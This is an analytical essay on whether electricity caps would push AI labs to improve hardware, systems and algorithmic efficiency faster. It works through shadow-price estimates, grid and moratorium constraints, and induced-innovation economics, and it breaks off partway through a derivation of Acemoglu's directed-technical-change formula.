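# Whether electricity scarcity would make AI labs improve efficiency faster

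## The question, and what efficiency means at an AI lab

Companies that build large artificial intelligence models run them on specialised chips in data centres, and the chips need electricity. A company that wants a more capable model, or more customers for the one it has, normally buys more chips and finds more power for them. It can also get more out of the power it already has by using better chips, using its chips more fully, or adopting methods that need less calculation for the same result. These are all efficiency gains, and they have come quickly for the past decade. It is an open question whether they would come even faster if electricity ran short, and the answer is of particular interest to people who study how governments might control AI.

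Suppose a lab has the money to buy as many chips as it likes, but its data centre's power supply stays at 100 megawatts for three years. The lab faces a power cap, which is a limit on the electricity it can draw, whether because of a law, the grid or delays in connecting a new site. The assumption about money is realistic for the largest developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to the filing it published before selling shares to the public (Forlini, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, includes a case study of Anthropic in *The finances of AI* and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. The assumption of a fixed power supply is more contentious.

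### Three uses of one power supply

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are in effect very large sets of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by passing huge amounts of data through the network and correcting it along the way. This takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI compares the energy used in the final training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, to a year's electricity for a town of 4,000 Americans.

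Inference means running a finished model, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. A single answer takes very little computation. But OpenAI has around a billion users, and according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about half of the company's computation in 2025 went to inference and the other half to research and training combined.

Before a lab commits to a big training run, its researchers test ideas on smaller ones, and most of the ideas fail. The computation used in these tests is called experimental compute ("compute" means both computing power and the work it does). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this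 spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for models that were never released. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so their share of the actual calculation is probably somewhat smaller than their share of the spending.

All three uses share the same power supply. If OpenAI's 2024 proportions still held in 2025, only about a twentieth of its computing went into final training runs, roughly half served customers, and most of the rest was research in the broad sense. A lab that cannot get more power therefore cannot protect its research just by postponing one big training run, and eventually has to choose between running experiments and serving paying users.

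### From electricity to effective compute

Four quantities determine how much a lab gets out of a year's electricity:

effective compute per year = electricity × operations per joule × share usefully employed × algorithmic efficiency

Electricity here means the energy the site draws in a year. A watt is one joule per second, so a site that draws 100 megawatts (10⁸ watts) for a year, or roughly 3 × 10⁷ seconds, uses about 3 × 10¹⁵ joules.

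Operations per joule is hardware efficiency, which depends on the chip and the number format it uses. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. Newer chips perform more operations per joule, so the lab in the example, which can still buy chips, can raise this factor by replacing old ones even though it cannot increase its total power use.

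Systems efficiency is the share of a site's electricity that is usefully employed, and it is reduced by two losses. The first is electricity that goes to other equipment instead of the AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the chips take only about 40% of the power in AI data centres. The second is the time chips spend waiting for data or for each other. Engineers measure this loss through utilisation, which is the rate at which the chips do a model's own calculations divided by the peak rate their vendor quotes. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training. If 40% of the power reaches the chips and utilisation is 30%, systems efficiency is 0.12. Unlike the other factors, it has a ceiling, because a share cannot exceed one.

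Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. If better methods reach last year's performance with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that does substantially better than the much older GPT-3 on a broad multiple-choice test, though both took the same amount of computation to train. The term "algorithmic efficiency" is a little misleading, since a good part of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

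In round numbers, the lab uses 3 × 10¹⁵ joules in a year. At 10¹² operations per joule, its chips could perform 3 × 10²⁷ operations. A tenth of those are useful, which leaves 3 × 10²⁶, enough for fifteen training runs the size of GPT-4's if the lab did nothing else. If algorithmic efficiency is 1 in this first year and rises to 3 in the next, the same building on the same power supply can do work that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ useful operations with the first year's algorithms.

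*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) uses a similar identity, in which computation equals power times time times efficiency, and splits efficiency into silicon, number formats, model architecture and systems. Lu calls the split heuristic because the terms interact, and the same caveat applies here. For example, changing the number format in software also changes how many operations a chip performs per joule. The interaction between electricity and algorithms is more serious. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress came from innovations that save proportionally more in larger training runs. If so, a lab that stops growing may lose some algorithmic efficiency, the fourth factor, along with electricity, the first.

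The fourth factor is also the hardest to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 times improvement a year. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates to get about 2.5 times. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Most concern training, while Tadepalli is mainly interested in inference. Tadepalli's preferred source for inference implies that the computation needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. A method can save much more computation in one use than in another, so strictly each use has its own algorithmic efficiency. To show that a power cap sped up improvement, a researcher would have to detect the change against a baseline that is uncertain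 by a factor of several.

### What "faster" could mean

"A power cap would speed up efficiency research" can mean that a larger share of a lab's effort goes into efficiency. It can mean that efficiency itself improves by more each year. Or it can mean that AI capability as a whole advances faster. People slide from one of these to another quite easily, and they can come apart. Suppose a lab has 100 research teams, and that under a cap twice as many of them work on efficiency but have to share the same machines for their tests, so that each gets half as much done:

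- Without the cap: 20 teams × 1 unit of progress = 20 units. Efficiency doubles, power triples, and effective compute grows sixfold.
- With the cap: 40 teams × ½ unit of progress = 20 units. Efficiency doubles, power stays flat, and effective compute grows twofold.

Effort on efficiency has doubled, but efficiency improves at the same pace as before, and the lab as a whole advances more slowly. A count of papers, patents or job advertisements would show the extra effort, but not the unchanged pace of efficiency gains or the lab's slower progress.

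Efficiency could speed up while capability slows down, and recent growth rates suggest how large the gap might be. OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to company disclosures reported by Epoch AI. Leading chips gain about 40% in operations per joule annually. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, and the share of computing capacity put to useful work stays constant, effective compute grows by 3 × 1.4 × 3, or about 12.6 times a year. (*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies growth in hardware, investment and algorithms in the same way and gets about 10.) If power were capped at a constant level, effective compute would grow 4.2 times a year. Even if the cap sped up algorithmic progress as its proponents hope, with a remarkable rise from 3 times a year to 4, effective compute would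 grow only 5.6 times a year.

To make up the whole loss, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve ninefold each year. Whatever the baseline, a lab that used to triple its power each year needs its other factors combined to grow by three times their previous annual multiple. OpenAI's expansion was unusually steep. A lab that had been doubling its power would need only twice the previous multiple, though even that is a lot to expect from a change in incentives.

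Effective compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Tadepalli models AI systems that take over the work of AI research, and separates the share of research tasks they can perform (capability) from the amount of work they get out of each unit of compute on those tasks (efficiency). In the model, neither can replace the other for long. If AI can do only some of the tasks, the ones left to humans eventually hold up progress. If it can do all of them, a fixed stock of chips leaves too little compute for each. Efficiency is the limiting factor in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that a real acceleration in efficiency would matter. But the model deliberately leaves out shortages of experimental compute, which may be the main difficulty under a power cap.

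### The argument in five premises

The argument that a power cap would speed up efficiency research and that the results would reach other developers depends on five assumptions.

1. The cap binds, meaning that it stops the lab from doing something it would otherwise pay to do. If chips or customers run short before electricity does, a limit on electricity changes nothing. A December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's overview argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.
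2. A binding cap raises the value of saving watts. A lab that can buy another megawatt will not pay more to save one than to buy one. When it cannot buy, a saved megawatt is worth whatever the lab could earn or learn with it. Economists call this the shadow price, and it can be far above the market price.
3. Research responds to that value. Managers have to move people and money, and there have to be savings left to find. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that built strong models under American chip restrictions, is the example people usually reach for.
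4. The shortage of computing power for experiments does not cancel the response. Sastry and colleagues note that compute is arguably a driver of algorithmic progress in its own right, because it lets researchers test more designs, enlarge the ones that work and notice effects that appear only at scale.
5. The gains spread to others. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that falling requirements will eventually let developers train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points the other way, since gains that grow with scale have favoured the developers with the most compute.

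Labs will put more effort into efficiency if the cap binds, saved watts become more valuable, and research responds. For efficiency to improve faster, that extra effort must also produce results despite the shortage of compute for experiments. None of the five premises establishes that capability would improve faster, which would require an efficiency gain large enough to outweigh the lost growth in power. Whether the gains spread is a separate question, and it could matter a good deal even if the pace never changed.

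Sastry and colleagues raised a similar idea in 2024 about a different restriction. They thought government scrutiny of training runs above a certain size "could further incentivize research into algorithmic breakthroughs", but noted that labs already have very strong reasons to look for such breakthroughs, because better algorithms increase the effective compute they get from the chips they own. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) still listed two related questions as unanswered: whether blocking access to compute increases algorithmic progress, and how far that progress depends on compute for experiments.

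The objection is strong against the claim that labs ignore efficiency until electricity is scarce, but weaker against the claim that scarcity would add to an existing incentive. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI had all the reasons to economise that Sastry and colleagues describe, and it still tripled its power each year. A binding cap would remove the option of adding power. How much more efficiency research would follow depends on how hard the lab was already trying, and on how much a saved watt is worth once the lab can't buy more.

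## When a power cap binds, and what a saved watt is worth

People call electricity scarce both when it is expensive and when it is unavailable. A lab facing high prices can still get as much power as it wants by paying more, whereas if power is unavailable, no payment will bring another megawatt to the site this year. Labs complain about power in both situations, but the reward for saving it is very different.

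An existing grid matches supply to demand mainly through prices. According to the magazine Works in Progress, the marginal cost of the next cheapest plant sets the price that every plant receives, and developers build whatever is most profitable at those prices. On the main Texas grid, maximum solar output rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 gigawatts in September 2025.

A new data centre can't pay that price until it has a connection, which can require a substation, high-voltage transformers and sometimes new power plants. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore treats "speed-to-power" as the main thing to understand about the market. Offering more money speeds up a connection less than one might expect. The consultancy CRA (2025) points out that a utility earns a return of around 10% on equity, a fraction of what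 a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company) typically earns on its spending, so the utility has much less reason to hurry.

### A gigawatt for a year

Take a site that draws 1 gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, around the clock and pays $60 per megawatt-hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so its power bill is:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 = $526 million a year

Electricity is a small part of what the site costs. Epoch AI models a typical American data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment and estimates a total cost of $8.5 billion a year, including the price of the chips and buildings spread over their working lives. The model uses a higher tariff, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, but its equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14%. Those inputs imply about $590 million a year for electricity, or 7% of the total. The upfront cost is larger than the annual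 cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia.

Doubling the tariff to $120 would raise the electricity bill by $526 million and the site's yearly cost by about 6%. The lab might install better cooling, but it would be unlikely to reorganise its research. In Epoch AI's model, shortening the assumed life of the chips from seven years to three raises the site's yearly cost from $7 billion to $13 billion, more than ten times the increase from doubling the tariff.

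Under a binding cap, the shadow price of power depends on what the extra computation earns. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, when the company had about 1.9 gigawatts, which comes to a little over $10 billion per gigawatt. Using $10 billion as a round figure, and ignoring the small differences between the site in this example and the one in Epoch AI's model, a saved megawatt-hour is worth:

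| The lab's situation | Value of one saved megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| It can buy more power at the tariff | $60 |
| Power is capped, and chips it already owns are waiting for power | about $1,140 |
| Power is capped, and it can buy more chips at the normal price | about $240 |
| Power is capped, but it cannot get more chips | $60 |

The $1,140 is $10 billion divided by 8.76 million megawatt-hours. It applies when the lab has already paid for the chips and the building, so nearly all the extra revenue is gain. If the lab still has to buy the equipment, it must first cover about $7.9 billion a year in costs other than electricity. That leaves $2.1 billion, or $240 per megawatt-hour, which is still four times the tariff. If the lab can't get chips to use the freed power, saving power only lowers its electricity bill.

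These values cover only the electricity saved. A method that lets a model answer the same question with fewer operations also frees chips, so it is worth much more than $60 even when power is plentiful. A lab short of chips therefore wants such a method whether or not power is scarce.

A shortage of capital also lowers the value. If a lab has enough other good uses for its money that it counts each dollar spent on equipment as $1.25, the $7.9 billion counts as $9.9 billion, and almost nothing remains. The lab wouldn't take another gigawatt at the ordinary tariff, so the cap no longer binds. The same happens if chips last only three years, because the site then costs more than it earns, but with a seven-year life the $240 rises to about $410. The shadow price of power is this sensitive because it is the difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in either can double it or reduce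 it to zero.

Average revenue is also an imperfect guide to what one more gigawatt would earn. The next customers may pay less than the present ones, but a lab may also want compute for research that will earn money only later, and labs' spending suggests they expect a lot from it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

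Land prices offer a rough check on what power is worth to buyers, because some land is sold with a grid connection. IB Interview Questions, a site for people applying to investment banks, cites the property firm Cushman & Wakefield for an average 2026 price for such land of $584,000 per megawatt in the main American markets, about 51% more than a year before. Spread over the life of a building at the rate in Epoch AI's model, that adds around $9 per megawatt-hour. If power were worth $240 per megawatt-hour to every buyer, $180 above the tariff, they would have reason to bid about twenty times as much for the land. Some desperate buyers probably paid more than the average, and a connection that arrives in three years is worth less than one that works today. Still, the price suggests that most buyers of powered land had other options in 2026.

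### How close the limit is in late 2026

Much of the physical shortage is in equipment. Horton (2026), who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, argues in *AI is going to run out of power* that the American grid cannot keep up with AI. Large gas turbines now commonly take more than five years to arrive, and high-voltage transformers have recently taken five years or more. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the NYU research institute DRI, puts the wait for transformers at four or five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom.

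Higher prices have been slow to fix this because, according to Horton, manufacturers remember the last boom. The industry added more than 200 gigawatts of American power plants between 2000 and 2005, and then the new demand disappeared. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, had to close factories and lay off a tenth of the staff in its transformer business. Manufacturers are now wary of building for a boom that might also end.

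The delays have reached data centres, but spending on their construction is still growing fast. Companies planned to open about 12 gigawatts of data centres in the United States in 2026. Horton cites a Bloomberg count in which only a third of that was under construction, and NYU DRI reports delays or cancellations for nearly half. NYU DRI also puts American spending on data centre construction at $49.5 billion up to the end of April 2026, almost quadruple the rate twelve months before.

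Political limits are newer. In July 2026 New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on new large data centres, which will last up to a year, ABC News reported. It covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), and came as more than 12 gigawatts of large projects of all kinds were seeking connections in the state. Legislators in fourteen states have introduced bills to restrict data centres. Maine's legislators passed a moratorium before New York acted, but the governor vetoed it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium on sites above 20 megawatts.

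Public opinion favours such measures. *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) cites a survey in which three-quarters of Americans opposed new data centres in their own communities. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against the industry in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, by CNBC's count.

So far, though, these restrictions are small compared with the national build-out. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted projects at $10 billion. That pays for about 0.8 gigawatts at the $12 million per megawatt that CRA uses for a large data centre, or less than 0.3 gigawatts at Bernstein's $35 million. A moratorium also leaves existing sites running, and developers can look for land in a neighbouring state. Moratoriums would cap a lab's power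 only if many states adopted them at about the same time.

CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* goes further than most in asserting that power is already the binding constraint on AI progress. It cites ASML, the maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which told investors in 2024 that energy use "could set a ceiling on training capability" if the industry did not deal with cost and power. ASML was warning about a possible future limit, which is a weaker claim than CSIS's claim about the present.

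The chip market is evidence against the stronger claim. A guide in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, updated in November 2026, covers why demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, so a company that expected to leave them in a warehouse for years would stop bidding for them. Persistent competition for chips therefore suggests that most buyers expect to have power for them, though some may have misjudged how soon.

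Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year and that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI expects the largest sites to keep growing through 2028.

Companies are planning for much more power. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta intends to build "tens of gigawatts this decade" (Quartz, 2026). Stargate, the data centre programme that OpenAI runs with partners, had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI, and should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. A serious power shortage ought to show up as delays in this thirtyfold expansion.

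In late 2026, power is probably a limit in particular places and for particular projects, and it makes expanding quickly expensive. The large labs' total power supply is still growing, though perhaps more slowly than they would like. In the opening example, by contrast, supply is fixed at 100 megawatts.

### Ways round a cap

A saved megawatt-hour is worth no more to a lab than the cost of getting another one by the cheapest means available. If a lab can generate its own electricity for $150 per megawatt-hour, two and a half times the grid tariff, then a saved megawatt-hour is worth at most $150, however much the lab earns from the computation. People who doubt that power will constrain AI mostly argue that labs have several such alternatives to grid power and can afford them.

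Ostrovsky (2026), writing for Epoch AI in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, argues that energy costs little compared with chips, so operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for power as well. The usual example is xAI, which brought a 140-megawatt data centre in Memphis online in 122 days with on-site gas turbines. The turbines pollute, and nitrogen dioxide levels nearby rose sharply. Horton's main objection is that this shortcut gets slower as more companies try it, because they all join the same queue for turbines.

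A similar dispute concerns solar panels and batteries on private networks. Both are quick to manufacture, and Horton accepts that they could supply a 100-megawatt site, but argues that a gigawatt site also needs high-voltage transformers, which take years to get whether or not the site connects to the public grid. If Horton is right, companies can more easily pay to avoid the wait for a grid connection than the wait for equipment.

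Data centres could also make better use of the existing grid. Grids have to be large enough for a few peak hours a year and have room to spare the rest of the time. According to Ostrovsky, American grids could have 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% through partial shutdowns at those peaks. For the gigawatt site above, losing 0.25% of its computation would cost about $25 million a year in revenue, which is tiny compared with the value of an earlier connection. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that advisers to the US energy secretary think operators can send some inference to less strained regions, though they would still need firm power from new plants.

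Labs can also spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Linking sites helps with a shortage at one location, but not with a national one. How much power linked sites could draw before the whole country ran short is poorly known. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a network of American sites could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts by 2030.

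Developers could move abroad, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract them. But American projects still progress faster than those in most other countries. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less computing power than one cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Epoch AI also warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt investment from the Gulf.

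Finally, a lab can replace old chips with more efficient ones, which needs no new connection.

How many of these routes stay open depends on what causes the cap. A slow grid leaves all of them open, at least in principle. A state moratorium blocks new sites only in that state. A law limiting a company's total electricity use worldwide would be much tighter, because on-site gas and foreign data centres would count towards the limit, and shutting down at peak hours would not raise it. Replacing chips and improving software would still help. The higher values in the table are therefore most plausible under such a law, or in the first months of a delay, when a lab has chips waiting and no time to arrange anything else.

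### How much faster efficiency would have to improve

OpenAI's power use tripled each year, which was unusually fast, so the growth of leading training runs is a more typical basis for estimating how much a complete power freeze would slow growth in effective compute. If the computation used in those runs grows 4.5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 13.5× a year. If power is frozen while hardware improves 2× a year and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows 6× a year.

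Growth rates compound, so logarithms are the right way to compare them. Something that grows 4× a year is growing twice as fast as something that grows 2×, because it doubles twice. To get back to 13.5×, the lab has to raise the rate of its efficiency gains as follows:

- All gains together: ln 13.5 ÷ ln 6 = 2.60 ÷ 1.79 = 1.45, a rise of 45%.
- Algorithms alone: ln 6.75 ÷ ln 3 = 1.91 ÷ 1.10 = 1.74, a rise of 74%.

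The 6.75 in the second line is what algorithms would have to deliver each year alongside hardware's 2×.

Epoch AI's data support the figure of 4.5× a year for growth in training compute. Its dashboard shows 5×, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6× given in its summary, and an earlier analysis used 4–5×. In that analysis, Epoch AI also found that the power used by the largest training runs grew 2.2× a year. Dividing 4.5 by 2.2 gives about 2, so a hardware gain of 2× might seem to come from this calculation.

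Better hardware is only part of the reason training compute has grown faster than power. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4× a year since 2020. The energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by 40% a year, and that of a broader set of chips by 26%. Multiplying annual growth of 2.2× in power, 1.4× in run length and 1.4× in chip efficiency gives 4.3×, close to the observed growth in compute. The chip figure compares chips using the same number format. Shorter formats, which store each number in fewer bits, improve efficiency further, so the true hardware gain is probably between 1.4× and 2× a year.

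Longer training runs are a poor substitute for more power. A nine-month run does more computation than a six-month one, but it occupies chips that could be doing other work, and the site's total computation per year stays the same. Labs also have economic reasons to stop at about nine months, a length that Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach around 2027. The table repeats the calculation with the lower hardware figure.

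| Yearly growth assumed, with algorithms at 3× | Effective compute, no cap | Effective compute, power frozen | Rise needed in all efficiency gains | Rise needed in algorithms alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4.5×, hardware 2× | 13.5× | 6× | 45% | 74% |
| Compute 4.5×, hardware 1.4× | 13.5× | 4.2× | 81% | 106% |
| Compute 5×, hardware 1.4× | 15× | 4.2× | 89% | 116% |
| Power 2.2×, hardware 1.4×, run length constant throughout | 9.2× | 4.2× | 55% | 72% |

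The two middle rows are harsh because they assume that runs keep getting longer without a cap and stop getting longer with one. The last row is a fairer guide to a lab's total computing because it leaves run length out of both cases. In that row, the rate of algorithmic progress has to rise by 72%, almost the same as in the first row, because algorithms have to replace the lost growth in power, which is about the same in both rows.

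The 3× for algorithms is the least certain input. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* starts from an estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5× a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives its 3× from the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, so that figure applies to inference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, argues that such estimates measure different things and agree only by coincidence. It estimates that improvements to the core learning method have raised efficiency by only about 30% a year since 2018, excluding better data and several other sources of progress.

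The essay also warns against counting the same gain twice. When engineers rewrite their software to work with a new chip's shorter number format, one analyst may count the gain as better hardware and another as a better algorithm. Multiplying the two figures overstates how fast a capped lab can progress, so lost power is harder to replace than the 45% suggests.

How much faster algorithms must improve to make up for a power cap depends heavily on how fast they already improve. If they improve 10× a year, well above most estimates, replacing power growth of 2.25× requires their rate to rise by only 35%. If they improve 30% a year, the rate must be about four times as high. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* would imply a smaller rise still, but its estimate is for reaching a capability level that some model has already reached. A frontier lab under a cap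 has to find new methods, and catch-up progress is weaker evidence of how fast it can do that.

After three years of frozen power, the lab in the first row would be where it would otherwise have been after about 25 months. With the lower hardware estimate in the second row, the figure would be about 20 months.

A complete freeze is also more severe than anything American labs faced in late 2026. Slower growth is closer to their situation. If a lab's power grew 1.5× a year instead of 2.25×, algorithms would have to improve 4.5× a year instead of 3× to make up the difference, a 37% increase in their exponential growth rate. Under a complete freeze, they would have to improve 6.75× a year.

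## Induced innovation: why scarcity might redirect research

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks tried to explain why so many inventions save labour. Capital in Europe had been growing faster than the labour force for centuries, which made labour relatively expensive. Hicks argued that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention", particularly to inventions that use less of whichever input has become more expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. If it applies to AI, a lab that cannot get more electricity will look harder for ways to save it.

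Economists took several decades to work out when scarcity would lead a profit-seeking firm to redirect its research. The answer depends mainly on the scarce input's share of the firm's total cost and on how easily other inputs can replace it.

### Salter's objection

The economist W. E. G. Salter rejected Hicks's idea in a 1960 book. He argued that when wages rise, "any advance that reduces total cost is welcome", whether it saves labour or capital (quoted in Rosenberg 1969, *The Direction of Technological Change*). By the same reasoning, a lab should value a dollar saved on chips as much as a dollar saved on electricity, however expensive electricity becomes.

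Salter also denied that any input is "relatively expensive" to a competitive firm. Such a firm buys each input until the last dollar spent on it adds as much output as the last dollar spent on any other. If electricity becomes more expensive, the firm uses less of it until those returns are equal again. Thirtle and Ruttan (1986) explain in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion of Technical Change* that part of the dispute was about definitions. Salter treated every design that existing science would allow as already available, so he would have counted an engineer's new power-saving design as a choice among existing options, which leaves very little for induced innovation to explain.

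William Fellner, another economist of the period, agreed with Salter about ordinary competitive markets but made an exception for "factor rationing to individual firms". A power cap is this kind of rationing, because the lab can't buy more electricity to restore its previous mix of inputs. The cap therefore acts like a higher electricity price, but that doesn't fully answer Salter's objection, since a dollar saved on chips is worth as much as a dollar saved on electricity. Salter missed that research usually produces percentage improvements, and saving 1% of a large bill saves more money than saving 1% of a small one.

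### Kennedy's frontier

Charles Kennedy's 1964 model assumes that a firm's researchers can improve how much it gets out of each of two inputs, but that faster progress on one means slower progress on the other. Solow (1967), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, calls this an opportunity cost, because technology can improve only so much in a given time and the firm has to choose a direction. Kennedy drew the possible combinations of progress as a curve called the innovation possibility frontier. The curve bulges outwards, so a firm that has neglected one input can start improving it while slowing progress on the other only a little.

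Let *e* be the yearly growth in what a lab gets from each unit of electricity, and *c* the yearly growth in what it gets from its chips, which here stand for all its other inputs. Let *s* be electricity's share of total cost. A 10% improvement in the use of electricity lowers total cost by about 3% if *s* is 30%, but by only about 0.5% if *s* is 5%. To make total cost fall as fast as possible, the lab will therefore

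maximise *s* × *e* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

among the points on the frontier. At the best point, one more percentage point of *e* costs *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) points of *c*. The lab in this model cares only about total cost, just as Salter insisted, and it still pays more attention to electricity when the electricity bill is larger.

Suppose a lab could raise either rate to 20% a year by neglecting the other, and that the combinations in between lie on a quarter circle, *e*² + *c*² = 20². The best ratio of *e* to *c* then equals the ratio of the two cost shares, which is 1 to 19 when electricity is 5% of cost and 3 to 7 when it is 30%.

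| | Electricity at 5% of effective cost | Electricity at 30% of effective cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress in using electricity (*e*) | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Yearly progress in using chips (*c*) | 20.0% | 18.4% |
| Yearly fall in total cost | 19.0% | 15.2% |

Effective cost includes electricity at its shadow price, so electricity could plausibly make up 30% of it under a tight cap. In the earlier example of a capped lab that can still buy chips, electricity's share is about 21%, or 36% if the chips last seven years. At the ordinary tariff, the share is closer to 5%.

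Progress on electricity becomes more than seven times as fast, while progress on chips slows only slightly. The quarter circle is arbitrary, and a straighter frontier would produce a larger shift. But on any frontier of Kennedy's type, a higher share for electricity never makes the lab focus less on it.

### Where the frontier comes from

William Nordhaus criticised this theory in a 1973 article, and some of his criticisms matter for AI labs. One was that Kennedy had replaced an unexplained rate of progress with an unexplained frontier. In the model, research costs nothing and the firm cannot move the frontier. Nordhaus had written earlier that about the only way to make such a theory fit competitive firms was to assume that "a new book of blueprints falls from the sky every period".

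The firm in Kennedy's model also maximises this year's fall in cost, whereas a real firm would care about profits over many years. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, explains why the early theorists avoided the more natural assumption. If a firm doubles all its inputs, its output doubles, and if it also doubles what it gets from each input, its output quadruples. A firm that could choose both, and sell any amount at the going price, would generally want to expand without limit, so the model would have no sensible solution.

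Nordhaus also thought that savings must run out. Kennedy's frontier stays the same however much a firm has already saved, but a data centre can't use less than zero electricity for cooling. Once a lab has made the easy savings, a higher shadow price will lead to less progress than the frontier suggests.

Later models dealt with most of this. In Nordhaus's model, the size of the research budget determines which techniques a firm can reach. Hans Binswanger treated research as repeated sampling, as when a plant breeder tests one seed variety after another, and assumed that firms weigh future costs and benefits. In his models, firms do more research on an input if they expect to spend more on it in the coming years, and less if savings on it become harder to find. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) provides some evidence that both matter, because it found that energy prices and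 the quality of existing knowledge each increased energy-saving innovation.

How much a power cap redirects research depends partly on how long labs expect it to last. A lab that expects a new grid connection in eighteen months has little reason to begin a three-year research programme on saving electricity, even if the shadow price of electricity is very high today. A permanent legal limit with a lower shadow price could easily have more effect on research.

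In the late 1990s, Daron Acemoglu and Michael Kiley introduced a different solution to the problem of firms that want to grow without limit. In their models, one group of companies develops technology and sells it at a monopoly price, and another group buys it and takes it as given. This describes Nvidia and its customers quite well, but it is less accurate for a lab that invents its own training methods. The models also suggest that a cap on a single lab would do little to change chip design, because Nvidia designs for a worldwide market.

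### How easily chips can replace electricity

Kennedy's model takes electricity's cost share as given. But a cap reduces the amount of electricity and raises its value, so the share could rise or fall. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, analyses this using two opposing effects. The price effect encourages research on the scarce input because each unit saved is worth more, while the market-size effect discourages it because the lab has fewer units on which to use the new technology.

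The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is zero, the firm must use them in fixed proportions. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in the relative price of electricity makes the firm use 2% less electricity relative to chips.

To derive Acemoglu's main formula, let *R* be the amount of electricity relative to chips, and *T* the level of electricity-saving technology relative to chip-saving technology.

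1. The payoff to improving an input is proportional to spending on that input, divided by the level its technology has already reached.
2. In the standard production function with a constant σ, spending on electricity relative to chips is proportional to (*T* × *R*)^((σ − 1)/σ).
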